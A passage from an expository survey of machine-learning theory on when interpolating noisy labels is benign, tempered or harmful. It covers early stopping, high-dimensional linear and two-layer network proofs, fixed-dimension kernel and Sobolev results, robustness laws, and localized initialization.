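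Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove the optimality by writing the test error in terms of how strongly the predictor responds along each eigenvector of XXᵀ/d. For an eigenvalue s, the ideal response is proportional to s/(s + b_c). A kernel that fits every label responds with s/(s + b), so it is ideal exactly when b = b_c. Stopping at time τ multiplies this response by 1 − e^(−τ(s+b)), which never gives the ideal shape for every s. An explicit ridge penalty can, by raising b to b_c. For the erf and ReLU kernels, early stopping is therefore better than full training but slightly worse than a well-chosen penalty.

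This result still relies on regularisation. The critical kernel contains exactly the right amount, and choosing that kernel requires knowing ε. Since b_c is above 0.57 for every positive ε, the erf and ReLU kernels always benefit from early stopping. The benefit can be small, however. For one kernel with b = 1.9, early stopping does not help until 26% of the labels are random, and in the plotted cases beyond that point it gains less than about half a percentage point.

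The model also does not explain the image experiments. Its rule is linear and its features are fixed, while the networks that showed no late harm learned deep features. The formula for b_c also assumes that the rule has no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training would produce a favourable balance between learning the rule and storing exceptions.

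### Whether early stopping is necessary

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise that large, deep image networks with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even with many random labels. Other experiments contradict the hypothesis in this general form. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with 96 parameters per example on MNIST with randomly replaced labels. With full training, the network fitted nearly all the labels and lost test accuracy, while early stopping kept test accuracy high even when many labels had been replaced. Hu and colleagues trained an 11-layer convolutional network to tell aeroplanes from automobiles with 20% of the labels wrong, and it did better with early stopping than with full training. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues on images of house numbers, networks stopped early approached zero error on clean labels as the training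 set grew, but interpolating networks did not.

The amount and placement of the noise may account for some of this disagreement. Random labels on automobiles need not affect predictions for cats and dogs, just as the mislabelled dog in the earlier example affected only photographs that were closer to it than to the others. In the control with random labels on cats and dogs, replacing 20% of the labels with coin tosses made only about 10% of them wrong, half the rate that Hu and colleagues used. Telling cats from dogs with a few thousand small images is also hard, so a network may still be improving on the task while it memorises, which would hide the harm. On MNIST, a network has little left to learn by the time it memorises. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the share of random labels only on automobiles, and all their networks had to tell cats from dogs, so their experiments do not show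 how much the amount of noise on cats and dogs or the difficulty of the task matters.

A practitioner can often find out whether stopping early helps a particular network by saving it at intervals and comparing the saved versions on held-out data. The held-out labels can be noisy if the noise is symmetric with ρ below one half, but small differences are harder to detect. If two versions disagree on 5% of inputs and ρ is 0.2, a test on 10,000 noisy labels estimates the difference in their clean errors with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. That is as large as the total increase in error from full training for the ReLU kernel in the table.

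## Proofs that fitting the noise can be harmless in high dimension

The harm done by a memorised wrong label depends on how many new inputs it affects. A small calculation shows that it may affect almost none when inputs have very many coordinates.

Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is yμ + ξ. The signal μ is a fixed vector with squared length 40. The noise ξ consists of d = 10,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn separately for each example. The training set has n = 100 examples, and 10 of them have the wrong label, so ρ = 0.1. The averaging classifier multiplies each training input by its label, adds the results to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x.

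The 90 correct labels each add μ to w and the 10 wrong ones each subtract it, so w is 80μ plus the 100 noise vectors, each with a plus or minus sign. The prediction agrees with a label if the label times w·x is positive. The table gives the typical size of this product.

| Input and label | From the signal | From its own noise vector | Total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, correct label | 3,200 | 10,000 | 13,200 | about 1,100 |
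| Training example, wrong label | −3,200 | 10,000 | 6,800 | about 1,100 |
| New example, true label | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 | about 1,100 |

The classifier therefore fits all 100 labels, including the wrong ones, but misclassifies only about 0.2% of new, correctly labelled examples. A noise vector's inner product with itself is about 10,000, while its inner product with another example's noise vector typically has a magnitude of about 100. The noise vectors are thus nearly orthogonal, so w can fit each example's label along that example's noise vector with little effect on other inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example works in the same way, but with correct labels.

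Together, the 100 stored labels add a random term of about 1,000 to the output on a new input. This term would be just as large if every label were correct. The wrong labels do harm only by reducing the multiple of μ from 100 to 80, which raises the clean error from 0.04% to 0.2%.

This classifier can interpolate harmlessly only if d is above roughly n‖μ‖² and well below n‖μ‖⁴, which are 4,000 and 160,000 here. With d = 1,000, an example's own noise vector contributes only 1,000, too little to outweigh the signal, so the classifier does not fit the wrong labels. With d = 1,000,000, it fits them all, but the random error on new inputs grows to about 10,000 and the clean error is 37%.

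### Spare directions in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined when the minimum-norm interpolator has low excess risk. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first k:

r_k = (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ) / λ_{k+1}

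R_k = (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ)² / Σ_{j>k} λⱼ².

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if the remaining variances are all equal, and are smaller if a few directions dominate. The strong directions end at k*, the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Beyond k*, there are enough weak directions for each training example to have one nearly to itself. The rank R_k* measures how thinly the fitted noise spreads over those directions.

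For label noise of variance σ², the expected excess risk is at least a constant times

σ² ( k*/n + n/R_k* ).

With high probability, the excess risk is at most a larger constant times a similar expression, plus a term for distortion of the true signal. This term is small if r₀/n is small. If k* exceeds a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ².

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy labels. The term n/R_k* follows from a short calculation. Let T be the sum of the weak variances. To fit the noise ε in one example's label, the interpolator adds about ε/T times that example's weak coordinates to the weights. After n examples, the weight in direction j has variance nσ²λⱼ/T². On a new input, that direction adds nσ²λⱼ²/T² to the squared error, and summing over the weak directions gives σ²n/R_k*.

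For example, a data set might have 1,000 training examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.001. If we ignore constants, k*/n and n/R_k* are both 0.01, so fitting the noise adds about 2% of σ² to the error. With only 2,000 low-variance directions, n/R_k* would be 0.5.

The condition on r₀/n matters even when all the labels are correct, because the weak directions can absorb part of the signal. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies an idealised case with one direction of variance 100, 50,000 directions of variance 1 and no label noise. With 500 examples, r₀ is about equal to n, and the interpolator puts half the correct weight on the strong direction. Its squared error on new inputs is about 25% of the error from always predicting zero. A predictor designed to overshoot the training labels reaches the same error with about 15 examples.

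In this theory, benign overfitting is rare if the input distribution stays fixed as n grows. In infinitely many dimensions, variances that fall like 1/(k^α (ln k)^β) allow it only if α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting is much more common if the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. The variances may then fall very quickly, as long as every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance. Summed over all directions, this extra variance must be much smaller than n, but not exponentially small.

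Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not directly apply to neural networks. The theorem requires features that are linear combinations of independent variables, and a network's features do not have this form, even in the kernel regime.

### Two-layer networks that fit wrong labels

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved a similar result for trained networks. Their inputs are again yμ + ξ, where the noise has independent coordinates and may be Gaussian. The chance of a wrong label can depend on the input but averages at most ρ. The network has one hidden layer of any width, with a smoothed leaky ReLU activation and output weights that stay fixed. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer on the logistic loss. For a large constant C, the theorem requires

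d ≥ C max( n‖μ‖², n² ln(n/δ) ), ‖μ‖² ≥ C ln(n/δ) and ρ ≤ 1/C.

It also requires small training steps and initial weights. With high probability, the network then fits every training label and satisfies

noisy error ≤ ρ + 2 exp( −n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd) ).

The proof shows that the clean error is at most the exponential term. For Gaussian noise and random flips, no method can improve on this rate except in the constants. The weights also move far from their initial values, so the result does not rely on the kernel regime.

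The main difficulty in the proof is that the signal points the wrong way for mislabelled examples, so their losses could stay high and dominate training. The near-orthogonality of the examples prevents this, because a training step on one barely changes the output on the others. An example with a high loss gets a larger update, which brings its loss down towards the others. The proof shows that the influences of any two examples on an update never differ by more than a constant factor, so a small minority of wrong labels cannot outweigh the rest.

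However, that constant is at least 16/γ², where γ is the activation's smallest slope. At γ = 0.1 this is 1,600, so the argument works only if fewer than about one label in 1,600 is wrong. The n² in the condition on d is also a worst-case allowance. Two noise vectors typically have an inner product of order √d, and the proof allows for n of these adding up in the same direction, so n√d must be smaller than d.

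These overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) uses this by analysing the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the noise vectors, which measure how independent the vectors are as a group. For Gaussian noise, these values lie roughly between √d − √n and √d + √n. At d = 4n, the smallest is about half of √d, even though pairs of examples may overlap noticeably. The required dimension is therefore only proportional to n. The result covers networks trained with the hinge loss or any method that approximately maximises the margin, but it requires two layers with fixed output weights and training data that a linear boundary can separate.

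### Separate patches for signal and noise

A second group of theorems uses a rough model of an image. Each input has two patches of d numbers each. One patch is yμ, and the other is Gaussian noise unrelated to the class. They might correspond to an object and its background. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches and adds the responses. In the formulas below, each noise coordinate has variance 1.

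In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) write each filter as its initial value plus a multiple of the signal vector μ and a multiple of each training example's noise patch. The proof tracks these multiples during training, since they measure how much of the signal the filter has learned and how much noise it has memorised. The activation is a ReLU raised to a power q above 2. With n training examples in dimension d, the network learns the signal and its test loss is small if n(‖μ‖/√d)^q is large enough. If this quantity is too small, the network memorises the noise patches and its test loss stays above a constant. For q = 3 and m filters per class, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is 10¹² for 100 examples and 10 filters per class.

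Every label in this theorem is correct. In this model the signal patch indicates the true class, so a network can fit a wrong label only by memorising the noise patch. In the favourable case the network hardly memorises the noise patches, so the result does not show that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added random label flips and used an ordinary ReLU. Up to logarithmic factors, d must be at least a large constant times both n² and n‖μ‖², and ρ must be below a small constant. When gradient descent has driven the training loss close to zero,

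- noisy error ≤ ρ + exp( −n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂d) ) if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁d;
- noisy error ≥ ρ + 0.1 if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃d.

In the second case, the clean error is above 10%. The averaging classifier behaves similarly. At d = 10,000, its ratio n‖μ‖⁴/d is 16 and interpolation is nearly harmless, but at d = 1,000,000, the ratio is 0.16 and the clean error is 37%.

### When the same model shows harm

Han and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, reach the opposite conclusion with the same training data model and the same type of network. At the end of the first of two training stages, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and its clean error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′. In the second stage, it fits a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and its clean error is then at least half the flip rate of the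 class with fewer flips. If 10% of the labels in each class are flipped, the clean error is at least 5%.

Han and colleagues assume that n‖μ‖²/d is of constant order, so the network learns the signal about as fast as it memorises. Kou and colleagues instead use conditions that make this ratio small, so memorisation dominates on every training example and there is no separate first stage.

The more important difference is in how the papers generate new inputs. Kou and colleagues draw a fresh noise patch for each one. Han and colleagues reuse the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example and add fresh noise to it, to imitate irrelevant features that recur, such as backgrounds. A new input can then contain the noise patch of a mislabelled example. If both have the same true class, the memorised patch pushes the prediction towards the wrong class and can outweigh the signal. If the new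 input belongs to the other class, the patch pushes the prediction towards the right one. This is why the lower bound is half the flip rate.

Fresh noise patches would probably remove most of this harm. The ratio n‖μ‖⁴/d equals (n‖μ‖²/d)² × d/n, and Han and colleagues require d to be at least of order n². Their ratio is therefore at least of order n, which is far inside the range that Kou and colleagues found harmless, although their theorem does not strictly cover this case. The averaging classifier depends even more on fresh noise. If each new input reused a training example's noise vector, the stored label would outweigh the signal, and the classifier would be wrong about half the time.

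Han and colleagues also trained a VGG network, a standard deep image classifier, to distinguish aeroplanes from automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class of most mislabelled images and later fitted their wrong labels. A method that attributes predictions to pixels highlighted features such as wings early in training and scattered background pixels later. Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels. The experiment supports the two stages, but it did not test whether recurring backgrounds caused the lower accuracy.

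### Flipping labels on purpose

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, use random label flips to prevent memorisation. Their training set follows the patch model and has correct labels. At each step, the algorithm draws a new set of flips, flipping each label independently with a small probability p. They assume that the signal is weak (n‖μ‖²/d is at most of constant order, up to logarithms) and that d is at least of order n².

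Ordinary gradient descent provably drives the training loss towards zero but has a clean error of at least 24%. With random flips, the training loss stays above a constant, but at some point in training the clean error is at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²), which is small when d is much larger than n².

Without random label flips, the gradients shrink once the network has memorised the noise patches, which happens before it has learned a weak signal. Flips keep the gradients from shrinking because, under the logistic loss, a flipped label produces the largest gradient when the prediction is confident. At a flip probability of p = 0.1, the average gradient on an example changes sign once its score for the given label reaches ln 9, or about 2.2. This limits memorisation, while the network continues to learn the signal, which all the examples share.

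The failure of ordinary gradient descent here depends on the network as well as the data. Huang and colleagues' conditions on the data overlap with those under which Kou and colleagues prove that interpolation is harmless, but Huang and colleagues square the output of each ReLU and use a different range of initial weights. Squaring makes a filter's strongest responses grow fastest, so memorisation that starts early can far outpace learning of the signal.

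The theorem does not cover annotators' mistakes, which stay the same at every step, so the method is not proven to remedy them. In an experiment on part of CIFAR-10 with added image noise, random label flips improved the test accuracy of a VGG network, and the improvement grew with the amount of image noise.

### Bias terms, other norms and transformers

Most theorems for linear classifiers omit the bias term, a constant that practitioners usually add to the output. Adding it is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, and this shared coordinate makes the examples' noise vectors slightly less distinct from one another. Kondo (2025) proves in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* that benign overfitting still occurs if the total variance of the noise is large enough. When the noise has the same variance in every direction, the existing conditions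 already guarantee that the total is large enough.

In other cases, the extra requirement with noisy labels is proportional to 1/ρ. It is therefore strictest when few labels are wrong, although Kondo describes it as stricter at high noise rates. The corresponding requirement for correct labels does not contain this factor, so the 1/ρ may come from the proof. Kondo notes that the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

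The choice of training algorithm can also matter. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero finds the interpolator whose weight vector has the smallest ordinary length, but other optimisers favour different measures of size. The widely used optimiser Adam, in some settings, favours the interpolator whose largest weight, in absolute value, is as small as possible. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies interpolators that minimise the ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values. Ordinary length is the case p = 2, and the largest absolute value is the limit p = ∞.

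They assume that the input coordinates are independent but not necessarily Gaussian. A few coordinates carry the signal, and N others have a small variance s². For p of at least 2, overfitting is benign when

s² N^(2/q) ≪ n ≪ N,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2, this means that there are many more weak coordinates than examples, but that their total variance is small compared with n, in agreement with Bartlett and colleagues. For p between 1 and 2, the theorem needs more weak coordinates. At p = 1.2, N must be much larger than n³.

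The result can fail at p = 1. Barzilai and Shamir construct a problem in which every coordinate takes one of two opposite values and the excess risk is at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. Gaussian inputs with the same covariance would give benign overfitting. The problem has so many coordinates that every pattern of signs across the training examples occurs in one of them. The norm needed to fit the remaining errors then depends on the largest error instead of their typical size, so a few extreme labels can distort the estimate of the signal. This example shows that a proof for Gaussian inputs may not extend to other inputs with the same variances. It does not establish that the failure is common in practice, because the proof uses more than 2n × 2ⁿ coordinates, or over 10³² for 100 examples.

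Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also learn from labelled examples in their input without changing their weights. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) flipped some of those labels in a simplified model, following earlier theory by Frei and Vardi. The model averages the inputs multiplied by their labels, applies a trained matrix, and takes the inner product with the new input. If the matrix is the identity, this is the averaging classifier. Chandrupatla et al. classify a run with 1,000 dimensions, 20 examples and 20% wrong labels as benign overfitting. This supports the private-direction account only for a linear model, because their classification tests of a commercial language model used correct labels.

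### How far real data meet the assumptions

Standard image datasets have far fewer input dimensions than these proofs require. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Even with C = 1 and no allowance for δ, the condition d ≥ n² ln n would permit only 30 examples. If d only had to be as large as n, the limit would be 3,072, which is also the largest number of inputs that can all be perpendicular to one another. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett leave open whether benign overfitting can occur in networks with more examples than input dimensions.

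A deep network might create private directions in its hidden layers, which can have more units than there are training examples. The theorems for two-layer networks do not cover this case, because they assume that signal and noise are already separated in the inputs. In a deep network, the noisy labels would also help determine the hidden features.

Interpolating networks also behave differently from what these theorems predict. The averaging classifier has a clean error of 0.2% when 10% of the labels are wrong, whereas the clean error of Mallinar and colleagues' image networks rose about one for one with the noise rate. Memorised labels must therefore have affected those networks' predictions on many new images. Photographs share objects, backgrounds and lighting, so Han and colleagues' recurring noise patches may be closer to real images than completely fresh noise is.

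The signal in the theorems is much simpler than a real visual category. In the classification models it is a single vector, identical in every example apart from its sign, and even averaging can learn it. The results show that a network can fit wrong labels and still learn a simple rule, but they don't explain how it learns a complicated one. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett expect generalisation to be much harder to analyse when the best classifier is nonlinear.

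The networks also have only two layers, with fixed output weights, so they cannot build complex features out of simpler ones. Han and colleagues do not know whether their two stages of training occur in deeper networks with standard components such as normalisation.

These theorems also require the dimension d to grow with the number of training examples n, and most of the network theorems require it to grow at least as fast as n². Collecting more data does not increase d, since adding photographs to a data set does not give each one more pixels. As n grows with d fixed, new inputs fall ever closer to the training examples, including the mislabelled ones.

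## Proofs that fitting the noise is costly in fixed dimension, and an exception

The nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest example of how fitting the noise raises error when the input dimension is fixed. With two classes and symmetric label noise at rate ρ, its error approaches ρ on clean labels and 2ρ(1−ρ) on noisy labels as the sample grows. At ρ = 0.1, these limits are 10% and 18%.

More data does not reduce the error from fitting noisy labels. Each training example determines the prediction for all inputs closer to it than to any other example. With n examples, this region contains 1/n of the probability on average. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, each wrong label determines the prediction for about 0.1% of new inputs, which adds up to about 10%. If 100,000 of a million labels are wrong, each determines the prediction for about 0.0001%, and the total is still about 10%.

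To do better, an interpolator must limit each wrong label's effect to a region much smaller than its share of the space. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) studies a rule that can do this. The rule predicts by a weighted vote over all the training labels, where each weight is 1/distance^β and distance is measured from the test point. The weight becomes infinite at a training input, so the rule interpolates. In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest example grows roughly like i^(1/d), so its weight shrinks roughly like i^(−β/d).

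If β = d, the weights fall like 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... Their sum grows without limit, and so does the average lead of the correct label, while the random part of the vote stays bounded. Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998 that overfitting is benign in this case. If β > d, the sum converges and a few neighbours determine the vote. Barzilai and colleagues prove that overfitting is then tempered, with a clean error of at most order ρ up to logarithmic factors. If β < d, distant examples keep a fixed share of the weight, and for some true functions the clean error stays above a constant that does not depend on ρ. This rule can therefore overfit benignly in any fixed dimension, but only if β = d.

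### Smooth functions stay wrong near wrong labels

Most theory concerns interpolators that are as smooth as the data allow. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) measure smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which combines the L^p norms of a function's derivatives up to order k. They consider every interpolator whose Sobolev norm is at most γ times the smallest possible. If d/p < k < 1.5d/p, then with high probability all these interpolators have excess risk above a positive constant, however large n becomes.

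The proof first bounds the smallest norm of an interpolator from above. One interpolator places a narrow bump at each training input, with height equal to the label. Neighbouring inputs are typically n^(−1/d) apart, so the bumps can be about that wide without overlapping. Each bump then adds about n^(kp/d − 1) to the p-th power of the norm, for a total of about n^(kp/d). The smoothest interpolator has at most this norm.

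Next, Karhadkar and colleagues show that a fixed fraction of the training examples have labels far from the best prediction and no neighbour closer than a constant times n^(−1/d).

The last step shows that the interpolator cannot move away from the noisy labels quickly near these examples. Over a distance s from an example, the p-th power of its change is at most a constant times s^(kp−d) times the p-th power of its norm on a small ball around the example. The balls do not overlap, so the p-th power of the norm on a ball is, on average, at most about γ^p n^(kp/d − 1). At s = c·n^(−1/d), the powers of n cancel and leave c^(kp−d) γ^p. If c is small enough, the function therefore stays close to the noisy label throughout a ball of that radius. Each such ball has probability of order 1/n, and there are order n of them, so the total added error does not shrink as n grows, just as with the nearest-neighbour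 rule.

The lower limit on the excess risk is proportional to γ^(−pd/(kp−d)). For d = 3 and k = p = 2 this is γ^(−6), so doubling the allowed norm makes the limit 64 times smaller. The theorem therefore does not rule out good interpolators that are much less smooth than necessary. The smoothness range it covers is also far from image classification. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers each, so with p = 2, k would have to exceed 1,536. A larger p permits fewer derivatives, and first derivatives are enough if p lies between d and 1.5d.

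Earlier results covered p = 2, where minimum-norm interpolation is a kernel method. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied the Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with the distance between two inputs. They proved that in any fixed odd dimension the interpolant's excess risk stays above a positive constant, even if the learner uses the data to choose the bandwidth, the distance over which the kernel falls. With a wide bandwidth, the interpolant stays wrong around each noisy example. With a bandwidth far below the spacing of the data, it drops to nearly zero between examples and misses the true function. They showed that at least one of these failures occurs at every bandwidth.

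Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended the result to even dimensions and to other kernels with smoothness between d/2 and 3d/4. Buchholz expects that the upper limit could rise to d. Beyond d the proof method fails, because the norm of the interpolator then depends on the distance between the closest pair of training inputs instead of the typical spacing.

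Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mind the spikes* that fitting the noise does harm even before interpolation, once the squared training error falls a fixed fraction below the noise variance, if the norm is comparable to the smoothest interpolator's. Their results cover the kernels of fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth, so a very wide network in the kernel regime, with the usual initial weights, cannot overfit benignly in regression when the dimension is fixed.

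### Small networks in low and high dimension

Outside the kernel regime, most proofs concern one-dimensional inputs. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) starts from Mallinar and colleagues' experiment, in which the true label is always +1 and some training labels are flipped to −1. It studies two-layer ReLU classifiers trained on the logistic loss until they fit every label. Such training leads towards networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the size of the weights while giving every example a margin of at least 1.

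In one dimension, all such networks have a clean error between a constant times ρ⁵ and a constant times √ρ, once n is large. This range narrows to a constant times ρ if no small change to the weights can shrink them without breaking the margins. Between a lone wrong label and the next correct one, the output of such a network rises in a straight line from −1 to +1, crossing zero halfway, where the nearest-neighbour rule would also switch labels.

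In high dimension, Kornowski and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign if ρ is below a constant, d is at least of order n² up to logarithmic factors, and the weights are close enough to the smallest possible. The network uses its bias terms to output +1 almost everywhere and fits the few −1 labels along directions that other training points barely share. The result can fail without bias terms. A network with two hidden units and no biases that fits a −1 label can be positive on at most half of the sphere, so its clean error is at least 50%.

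Experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples showed a gradual change between these extremes. When d was small relative to n, the clean error rose in proportion to ρ. As d increased relative to n, the error came to stay near zero except at high noise rates. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference. Kornowski and colleagues have no proof for fixed dimensions above one, so the experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, which used ten, remains unexplained. They also have no high-dimensional proof for a true label that varies with the input.

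In regression, the conclusion can depend on the error measure. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, also studied inputs with one coordinate. They took the two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights among those that fit the labels, and measured the average of |prediction − label|^q. Overfitting is tempered for 1 ≤ q < 2, which includes the absolute error, but catastrophic for q ≥ 2, which includes the squared error.

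The cause is spikes between training points. The network sometimes extends the steep lines from the gaps on either side of a middle gap until they meet, which saves a bend. The height of the resulting spike is proportional to the length of the middle gap divided by the longer of the two side gaps. For the height to exceed h, both side gaps must be shorter than about 1/h of the middle one, and the probability of this is of order 1/h². The average of the height's qth power is therefore finite only when q is below 2. If the training inputs are evenly spaced, a spike can at most double the height, and overfitting is tempered for every q.

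Joshi and colleagues also found that the expected error is infinite even for q = 1, because the line through the first two points continues to the edge of the interval and can be extremely steep. Mallinar and colleagues defined their categories by expected error, so under their definition this network is catastrophic for every q, but its absolute error is moderate for nearly all large training sets. In classification only the sign of the output matters, so the height of the spikes does not affect Kornowski and colleagues' result.

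### Steep functions and fragile predictions

An interpolator that confines a wrong label to a small region must change quickly at the region's edge. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. When n training inputs are spread over a d-dimensional domain of fixed size, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, so fitting different labels on them requires L to be at least of order n^(1/d). This quantity is 10 for 1,000 examples in three dimensions but about 1 for 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates, so in high dimension the spacing alone does not force the function to be steep.

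A limited number of parameters can still do so. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a function with P parameters has a squared training error at least ε below the noise variance σ², then with high probability

L ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/P),

up to constants and logarithms. The parameters must not be too large, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimension.

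The proof is short when the labels are random signs. A function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed in advance, rarely takes both values, so its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with P parameters behaves like about exp(P) separate functions, up to logarithms. One of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/P). A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting alone. Without isoperimetry, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), the bound weakens to order √(n/P), which no longer forces the function to be steep once there are more parameters than examples.

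Bubeck and Sellke describe their application to real images as highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels in MNIST with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and estimated that a network would need one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks became robust on MNIST with between 200,000 and three million parameters.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) and *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) study how fitting label noise makes predictions vulnerable to small changes in the input. An interpolator gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled training input, so anyone who can move a new input a small distance onto one of these can cause a mistake. Suppose that 0.1% of inputs lie within this distance of any given point. With 50,000 examples and ρ = 0.1, the chance that a new input has a mislabelled example within this distance is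 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or 99.3%. This holds for every interpolator, including one with almost zero error on unaltered inputs. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise finds that benignly fitted noise makes the error under such changes increase sharply, even when the true function is robust.

### A smooth estimate with narrow spikes

The Sobolev theorem excludes only interpolators with nearly the smallest norm, and Haas and colleagues used this freedom to construct a benign one. They add two kernels. One is smooth, and the other has height r and falls to almost zero over a distance far below the spacing of the data. On the training set, the narrow kernel is almost zero between different examples, so the kernel matrix is approximately

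G + rI,

where G is the matrix of the smooth kernel and I is the identity matrix.

As in the Rules-and-Facts model, the interpolator therefore predicts like ridge regression with penalty r, except very close to a training input. There the narrow kernel adds a spike that makes up the difference between the ridge prediction and the noisy label. The narrow kernel, rather than high dimension, now provides the extra similarity of each input to itself, so the method works in any fixed dimension. Haas and colleagues prove that the excess risk vanishes if r and the width of the spikes shrink at suitable rates, with r measured relative to the smooth kernel and the penalty scaled by n.

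They also transferred the idea to networks by adding a small, high-frequency wave, about 0.014 sin(100x + π/4), to the usual ReLU activation function. A two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units then fitted 15 noisy points on a circle with nearly optimal test error, while an ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. Their proof covers the kernels but not finite-width networks.

### Hidden units that start on small caps

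*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) gives a proof for finite networks with the ordinary ReLU. The November 2026 version covers inputs spread evenly over a sphere in any fixed dimension d ≥ 2 and labels between −1 and 1. The network has one hidden layer and fixed output weights, and gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps trains the hidden weights and biases on the squared error.

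The initial weights are unusual. A few "global" units start with Gaussian weights and respond to large parts of the sphere. All the others are "local". Each local unit has a random centre on the sphere and initially responds only to inputs in a cap, the region within distance a/2 of that centre. The centres do not depend on the training data, but the radius must shrink as n grows so that, with high probability, all training inputs are more than 2a apart and each local unit responds to at most one of them.

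Because no local unit responds to more than one training input, the kernel matrix in the limit of infinite width is exactly a multiple of G + rI, where G now comes from the global units. As before, the predictor splits into a global part, which approaches ridge regression, and spikes from the local units, which fit the residuals. The root-mean-square size of the spikes over the sphere is at most √(n·a^(d−1)). For 1,000 examples in three dimensions, this bound is about 0.0035 with the radii that Park and colleagues prescribe, although a spike can be as large as the label noise at an individual training input.

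For the finite network, they prove that with probability approaching one, the weights stay close enough to their initial values for this description to hold throughout training. At every time after a certain point, both the training error and the excess risk go to zero as n grows. The weights also converge to a network that fits every label exactly and has vanishing excess risk, so early stopping is unnecessary.

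The result applies to wrong class labels as well as numerical noise. If the true labels are ±1 and ρ = 0.1, the best prediction in squared error is 0.8 times the true label. A prediction with the wrong sign is off by at least 0.8, so the clean error is at most the excess risk divided by 0.64. The clean error therefore goes to zero, whereas that of the nearest-neighbour rule stays at 10%. Park and colleagues also give a rate of n^(−1/2) for the excess risk, but only for true functions in the space generated by the global kernel. Those functions are continuous, so the rate does not cover classes that meet at a sharp boundary.

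The costs are extreme. The table uses their settings for the n^(−1/2) rate, ignoring logarithms in the general formulas.

| Quantity | Growth with n | Value for n = 1,000 and d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap radius | n^(−2/(d−1)) | about 0.00005 |
| Share of global units | n^(−5/2) | about one in 20 billion |
| Width sufficient for the proof | n⁸ + n^(6+8/(d−1)) | about 10³⁰, before constants and logarithms |
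| Training time (step size × number of steps) | n³ | about 2 × 10¹² |

The width has to be large partly because the caps are so small. In this example, a random cap has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a given training input, and the network needs many such units for every input. The small caps also slow training, because few units can help to fit any one label. The proof gives an upper bound on the required width, and Park and colleagues leave open the best possible width and training time.

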